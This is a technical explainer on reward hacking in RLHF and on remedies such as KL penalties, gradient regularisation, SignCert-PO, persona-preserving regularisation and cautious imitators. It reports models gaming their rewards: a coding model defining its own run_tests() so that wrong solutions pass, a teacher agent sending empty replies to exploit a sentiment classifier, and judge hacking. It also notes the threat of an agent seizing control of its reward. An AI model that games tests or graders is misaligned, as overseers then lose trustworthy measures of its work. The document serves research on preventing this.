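Lowering β makes hacking worse only when the proxy reverses the sign of the reward gap. Real reward models make both kinds of error, which helps explain why the gold score first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference.

Tests of β can therefore give different results without contradicting each other. Larger values made the KL level off in Gao and colleagues' experiment, reduced both length and quality in the ODIN experiments, and made no clear difference in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A given β is not equally strong in the three studies, because their reward scales and training methods differ. Comparing s/β for a known hack would be more informative, but it requires measuring the hack's reward advantage as well as the average score.

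### Alternatives to a larger β

Developers could instead retrain the reward model on new labels as the policy changes. If they do this k times at equal steps in d, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gold score of b × d × ln k. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, four rounds would raise the score at 20 nats from 1.8 to 4.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

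Another option is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss in gold reward then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for n models, provided their errors are independent and average to zero. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the models share, so an undesired output that every model scores too highly keeps its reward advantage.

Two newer methods change the update that the policy makes instead of the reward model.

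#### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that hacks often occupy sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy or its responses changes the reward a lot. They replace the KL penalty with

average reward − γ × (length of the policy gradient)²

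where γ sets the strength of the new penalty. Differentiating the squared length exactly would be expensive. Their method computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the size of the step, approximates the term it needs.

The supporting proof first shows that, at a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards. It then shows that if the true reward changes smoothly, having fewer such pairs means fewer errors in the proxy. The proof assumes continuous actions and a meaningful distance between them, neither of which a language model naturally has. It also doesn't cover rewards that are wrong across a broad, flat region.

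The two-class model shows how this differs from a KL penalty. With a single adjustable log odds, the gradient is sp(1 − p), so the new objective is sp − γs²p²(1 − p)². If γs is above about 5.2, a rare hack stops growing at the share where

2γs × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) = 1

For a small share, this is roughly p = 1/(2γs), so a hack with a larger reward advantage stops at a lower share, whereas under reverse KL it would reach a higher one.

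| Hack starting at 1% | Advantage of 1 point | Advantage of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, γ = 10 | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.5 | 6.9% | 35.5% |

This method doesn't penalize a policy that always hacks, because the gradient there is zero, so complete hacking is still the best outcome under the objective. With γ = 10 and a one-point advantage, a hack that already makes up more than about 40% of outputs grows to 100%. The method also holds back rare good answers in the same way as rare hacks. A real network has many parameters, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict a training run.

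Ackermann and colleagues report that their method did better than a KL penalty in several settings. GPT judges preferred its summaries, and it reduced excessive focus on answer format in mathematics problems and prevented hacking of a language-model judge. In one experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained on school mathematics using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with access to the correct answers. Without regularisation, the gradient norm jumped as the model began to hack the judge, and its true accuracy collapsed. Regularisation prevented this collapse, and accuracy ended higher.

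The method's advantage over a KL penalty depends on how well the researchers tuned β. If β is too small, the penalty can lose most of its benefit, as happened in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic task.

The paper also offers an explanation for why reference resets work. These keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Resets led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. They also remove the fixed limit that the penalty places on how common a rewarded fault can become. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every round adds s/β to the fault's log odds. At β = 0.5 and s = +1, a fault that starts at 1% of outputs rises to 6.9%, then 35.5%, then 80.3%.

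#### Discounting uncertain updates

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes SignCert-PO, which works on individual responses. A response's advantage is its reward minus its group's average reward. If an error in the reward model changes the sign of a bad response's advantage from negative to positive, training reinforces that response.

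Most reward models compute a score by multiplying a list of internal features by a list of weights. SignCert-PO finds the smallest change to those weights that would flip the sign of a response's advantage:

radius = |advantage| / distance of the response's features from the group's average

It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the assumed size of the error in the weights. The table shows this calculation for three responses from a larger group, with ε = 0.1.

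| Advantage | Feature distance | Radius | Multiplier | Advantage used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.025 | −3 | −0.3 |

The first two responses have equal rewards, but the second has unusual features, so training reinforces it much less. The third scores slightly above average but becomes less likely, because the method allows negative multipliers. Ono and colleagues set ε from the radii in each batch. Choosing the 20th percentile, for example, reverses the direction of the update for a fifth of the responses.

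SignCert-PO was tested on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following instructions, with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. In most settings, its responses had a higher win rate under a gold reward model than those from a standard GRPO variant, an ensemble of reward models and two other methods designed to resist reward hacking. A win over the GRPO variant is evidence against the KL penalty only to the extent that the variant used a well-chosen β.

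The method needs no additional reward models or access to the original preference data, so it is easy to add to existing training. Its weakness is that it doesn't protect well against a reward model that gives wrong scores with high confidence. A convincing invented citation may have ordinary features and a large advantage, which gives it a large radius and nearly full weight. The KL penalty at least accounts somewhat for how rare such answers were under the reference policy.

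## Models that cheat on code tests: the cost of a strong penalty and the choice of reference

Programming tasks allow a direct check for reward hacking, because a second set of tests can show which programs passed the first set despite being wrong. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such a task to compare the ordinary KL penalty with one applied under a different prompt from the training prompt. Their starting model almost never cheated, which made it a good reference policy. Other work examines reference policies that perform poorly or that only imitate people whom developers trust.

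### A grader that the model can overwrite

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 200 GRPO updates on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. Each problem ends with a note that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. If the response defines its own function of that name, the training grader accepts the response as long as the function runs without an error, so a function that does nothing passes. A response earns 3 points for passing either the real tests or its own, plus 0.5 points if its code compiles.

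A response counts as a hack if its solution is wrong but passes a `run_tests()` function that the response itself defines. The measure excludes correct solutions that overwrite the tests.

The task comes from *Steering RL Training* (2025). The paper found that before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of responses. Models typically found the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps, and the final models hacked in about 79% of responses to the evaluation problems. In another 14%, they gave a correct solution but also overwrote the tests.

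Zhao and colleagues trained most of their models with a system prompt describing an expert Python programmer. They then tested every model with that prompt, with no system prompt, with "You are a helpful assistant", and with an instruction not to hack. Inoculation prompting, one of the comparison methods, instead uses a training prompt that explains the loophole and permits its use, in the hope that the model won't cheat without permission. The tables give means and standard deviations.

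| Accuracy (%) | Programmer | No system prompt | Helpful | Anti-hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 38.0 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 39.3 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 45.4 ± 6.3 | 43.3 ± 2.4 | 43.3 ± 5.2 | 44.0 ± 5.5 |
| GRPO, ordinary KL penalty | 40.7 ± 1.8 | 42.0 ± 2.4 | 38.9 ± 2.1 | 39.6 ± 2.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1 ± 3.7 | 40.0 ± 0.7 | 39.6 ± 5.6 | 37.8 ± 3.0 |
| PPR (the new penalty) | 44.2 ± 3.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 | 42.7 ± 1.2 | 44.9 ± 3.4 |

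| Hacks (%) | Programmer | No system prompt | Helpful | Anti-hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 49.8 ± 7.8 | 41.8 ± 6.2 | 54.7 ± 7.2 | 53.6 ± 8.7 |
| GRPO, ordinary KL penalty | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 42.7 ± 10.4 | 23.3 ± 17.4 | 45.1 ± 11.5 | 39.1 ± 14.8 |
| PPR (the new penalty) | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

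Without a penalty, 49.8% of responses under the training prompt were hacks and 45.4% were correct, leaving fewer than 5% as ordinary failures. The untrained model had failed 62% of the time, so hacks mostly replaced wrong answers that the grader would have rejected. Explicitly telling the model not to hack made no difference.

The figures are consistent with one response to each of 150 test problems in each of three training runs. If so, PPR's 0.2% is a single hack in 450 responses. Even at a true rate of 0.7%, about one in twenty samples of 450 responses would contain no hacks, so we can't tell from the zeros whether hacking rose or fell from its original 0.09%.

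### What the ordinary penalty did

With a coefficient of 0.05, the ordinary penalty prevented the outbreak of hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty suppresses hacking largely by preventing useful change. Ackermann and colleagues similarly argue that staying close to the starting model keeps a proxy reward accurate but limits what the policy can learn.

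However, Zhao and colleagues report results for the ordinary penalty at only one coefficient, which is higher than usual in recent work with verifiers. A smaller coefficient might have kept more of the accuracy gain, or it might have failed to prevent the hack.

Based on the steady-state formula, the absence of hacks was also probably temporary. On a problem that the reference never solves but hacks in 0.09% of responses, a hack scores 3 points more than a failure, so s/β is 60 and the steady-state share of hacks is almost 100%. Keeping that share below half would require a β above 0.43, or above about 0.29 if GRPO's rescaling reduces the reward gap to 2 points. On problems that the reference often solves, hacks would stay rare at the optimum, because correct answers receive the same reward as hacks.

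The penalised runs must therefore have stopped far from the optimum. The simple gradient model doesn't explain why they contained no hacks, since in that model a β of 0.05 delays the hack by only about 2%. A more likely explanation is that different responses share parameters. The penalty applies to every token of every response, so it may limit broader changes in the policy that make the hack easier to find. A longer run could show whether the penalty prevents hacking or only delays it.

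### Moving the penalty to another prompt

Persona-preserving regularisation (PPR) also uses reverse KL with a coefficient of 0.05, but it measures the divergence on different responses:

1. The model answers problems under the programmer prompt, and GRPO updates it from the rewards as usual.
2. The model also writes responses with no system prompt. At each token, PPR compares its next-token probabilities with those of the initial model, again with no system prompt, and penalises the difference.

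No term directly penalizes changes in the responses that earn rewards. PPR assumes that a model has a default persona, its usual behavior without special instructions, which also influences how it behaves under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues want to preserve that shared behavior while letting the model improve under the programmer prompt.

PPR penalises only the part of a change in the model that also appears without a system prompt, so skills learned specifically for the programmer prompt add nothing to the penalty. This could explain why PPR kept most of the accuracy gain, reaching 44.2% under that prompt compared with 45.4% for unpenalised GRPO.

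The penalty also doesn't apply to hacks specific to the programmer prompt. The optimum under PPR is therefore a model that hacks freely under the programmer prompt and behaves as before without it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training didn't reach this optimum because discouraging hacks without the prompt also made them rarer with it, so GRPO had few examples to reinforce.

Their supervised experiments support this explanation. They fine-tuned the same model on demonstrations of reward hacking under the "helpful assistant" prompt, with a forward-KL penalty on responses without a system prompt. Hacking under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 10.7%, but under the training prompt it was 74.2%, slightly more than without the penalty. So when the training data directly demonstrates the hacks, PPR mostly limits them to the training prompt rather than removing them.

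Zhao and colleagues also varied PPR's coefficient from 0.01 to 1. At every value, hacking stayed at or below 0.7% under the four test prompts, and larger coefficients mainly reduced accuracy. With the coefficient at 0.01, the model still hacked in 7.6% of responses to a prompt that explained and permitted the loophole.

The evidence that PPR preserves accuracy better than the ordinary penalty is suggestive but limited. The difference under the training prompt is 3.5 points, and the standard deviations for the two methods are 3.8 and 1.8 points. PPR was ahead under all four prompts, but these are four tests of the same few trained models. Using the same coefficient also doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, because they apply to different responses. A fairer test would run both at several coefficients and compare accuracy at equal rates of hacking.

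### What a better reference is worth

Both penalties used a reference model that rarely hacked. Under the formula logit p* = logit p0 + s/β, switching references changes the steady-state share p* as much as changing the reward gap s by β times the difference in the references' log odds of hacking.

Suppose a developer replaces a reference that cheats half the time with one that cheats 1% of the time. Their log odds of cheating differ by 4.6, so the replacement has the same effect as deducting 2.3 points of reward for cheating at β = 0.5, but only 0.23 points at β = 0.05. The choice of reference therefore matters most when the penalty is strong. If the developer instead keeps the original reference at β = 0.5 and deducts one point for cheating, 12% of outputs at steady state are still cheats. If the grader rewards cheating and correct answers equally, the optimal policy cheats as often as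 the reference at every β.

A reference policy can also avoid cheating but perform the task badly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) argues that a large divergence-penalty coefficient β then keeps the policy near the reference's poor performance, while a small β lets it exploit errors in the reward. If no value in between works well, the developer has to correct the reward.

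Their method keeps the original reward and adds a learned correction. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward and collects preferences between that policy's behavior and the reference's. If the original reward ranks a pair correctly, the method discourages any correction. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the method favors lowering the reward of the worse behavior over raising that of the better one. In the two-class formula, this reduces s for undesired behavior and leaves β and p0 unchanged.

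Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks like those Laidlaw and colleagues used. Several of the reference policies came from imitating a few demonstrations. They used the true reward to choose the best divergence and coefficient for the penalised baseline. Repairing the reward still gave better policies than this baseline. It also worked with a randomly initialised reference, which served only as a source of comparisons.

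However, the repair method had more information, because each round used between 361 and 6,241 preferences that the researchers simulated from the true reward. The result therefore shows that targeted labels help when the reference is weak, but a penalty may still be useful when such labels are unavailable. None of the tasks involved a language model.

### Several references at once

A developer who doubts any single reference can penalise divergence from several, giving each a weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1:

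objective = average reward − β × Σ αᵢ KL(policy || referenceᵢ)

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact optimum. Because KL is an average of log ratios, the weighted sum contains Σ αᵢ ln refᵢ(y), which is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean. The penalty therefore equals the KL from one combined reference plus a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. The combined reference is

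combined(y) = ref₁(y)^α₁ × ref₂(y)^α₂ × … / normalising constant

and the optimum multiplies it by exp(r/β) and normalises, just as with one reference.

If the references divide probability within each class in the same way, the combined log odds of an undesired output are the weighted average of the references' log odds. Two equally weighted references with undesired shares of 1% and one in a million act like a single reference with a share of 0.01%. Mixing their outputs equally would give 0.5%, which is also the effective starting share under a forward-KL penalty towards both. The paper replaces an earlier approximation, a weighted harmonic mean, which would give about two in a million.

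A geometric mean also suppresses faults that the references don't share, though it doesn't reduce shared ones in this way. Suppose each of two references cheats in about 10% of responses, one almost always by editing the test file and the other almost always by hard-coding answers. If each uses the other's method in 0.1% of responses and their honest answers have the same distribution, cheating makes up 2.2% of the combined reference's responses.

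Real models also write different honest answers, and the geometric mean suppresses those in the same way. The benefit therefore depends on the references agreeing more about good responses than about bad ones. A correct solution that only one reference is likely to produce becomes less likely, and a solution with zero probability under even one reference disappears.

### Closeness to an imitator

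Pretrained language models learn to predict text that people wrote. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do*, by Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, argues that a penalty towards such a model may not keep a policy close to what those people would do, even if they are entirely trustworthy.

The first problem is that a small KL(trusted || imitator) and a small KL(policy || imitator) don't guarantee a small KL(policy || trusted). Imitation learning is meant to reduce the first, and the penalty is meant to reduce the second. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, while both the imitator and the policy take it 1% of the time. The first divergence is 0.01 nats and the second is zero, but KL(policy || trusted) is infinite.

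The main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. The argument has five steps:

1. Choose a simple event that has never happened before. For every hypothesis about the people, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until that event and then acts to obtain nearly the highest possible reward.
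2. Describing the twin takes Δ extra bits, enough to specify the event, the reward and a search for a high-reward policy. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior weight, so the twin has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
3. Until the event happens, the original and the twin predict the same actions, so data about the people's behavior cannot change the ratio of their weights.
4. After the event, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's prediction therefore follows the high-reward policy.
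5. An agent that adopts this policy has a total KL from the imitator of at most Δ ln 2 nats, however long it continues. The theorem itself gives a looser limit of Δ/ln 2.

If the prior odds of a hypothesis against its twin are 1,000 to 1, the imitator still assigns the twin a probability of 1 in 1,001 when the event occurs, so following the twin adds at most 6.9 nats of KL. The agent's first few actions raise the probability the imitator assigns to the twin, and therefore to the twin's later actions, so those actions add little KL. If Δ were 100 bits, the lifetime limit would be 69 nats. A cap of 0.001 nats per action would allow 1,000 nats over a million actions, far more than the agent needs.

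More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that high-reward policies can have a small KL from the imitator, but it doesn't show that such policies are harmful. The paper argues for that separately, on the grounds that an advanced agent could get the highest reward by taking control of how people assign it. Someone who trusts the reward could accept the theorem without being alarmed. The paper also acknowledges that its ideal imitator is unrealistic.

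The paper proves that an absolute-difference constraint increases the probability only of actions that maximise reward, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself. It therefore does not recommend replacing KL with such a constraint.

### The silent teacher

The same paper tests part of the argument with an agent trained to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained to predict text, played the student and was also the reference policy. A separate classifier scored the student's replies from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and those scores were the reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

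The researchers had trouble finding a suitable fixed penalty. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. They instead set a strict limit on total KL, 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent gained much less reward than the others.

With 20 nats of KL allowed, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5 points each time. Most of the KL came from the agent's first few empty replies. After those, Mixtral assigned high probability to further empty replies, so the agent could continue with little added KL. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all its allowance to move the conversation towards silence but had only moderate success.

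GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the untrained model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the KL limit, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats. They recommend that developers consider total KL, since KL per token can look small even when most of a long conversation has changed.

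A policy with a KL of 10 nats can produce, every time, a behavior that makes up one in 22,000 of the reference's outputs. The paper argues that teachers who repeatedly say nothing are probably rarer than that in real conversations, so the agent was further from human behavior than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but nobody measured it. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can redirect an imitator into a simple pattern with only a small KL. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the highest-reward policies are generally simple.

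The untrained coding model cheats 0.09% of the time, so a policy that always cheats can have a KL divergence of only 7 nats from it. A limit of 10 nats per response would therefore allow such a policy.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to use a more cautious imitator as the reference. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe one that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The leftover probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator for help.

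Suppose three hypotheses assign a dangerous action probabilities of 2%, 0.5% and 0%, and assign the remaining probability to a safe action. The cautious imitator gives the dangerous action 0% and the safe one 98%, and it asks for help 2% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian average would give the dangerous action a nonzero probability, which a policy could then amplify.

If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, the cautious imitator used as the reference never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. It therefore gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. This supplies the step missing from the earlier argument.

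Nobody yet has a practical way to build this imitator for a large language model. Using the lowest probability from an ensemble of models might approximate it, but the paper expresses reluctance to recommend this where failure could be catastrophic, since every model might miss the same possibility. People must also be available when the imitator asks for help, though it needs them less often as it learns.

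In an online discussion of this kind of restraint, one participant argued that past behavior is probably a reliable guide to a new situation wherever past rewards are, so staying close to an imitator may be no more limiting than relying on rewards. Another replied that rewards extend further than behavior, since someone could reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if they would never think of taking the intermediate steps. The reply seems strongest for tasks on which developers want the model to outperform its demonstrators. The paper accepts this limitation and claims only that its approach could lead to systems that are somewhat better than humans and avoid catastrophe.
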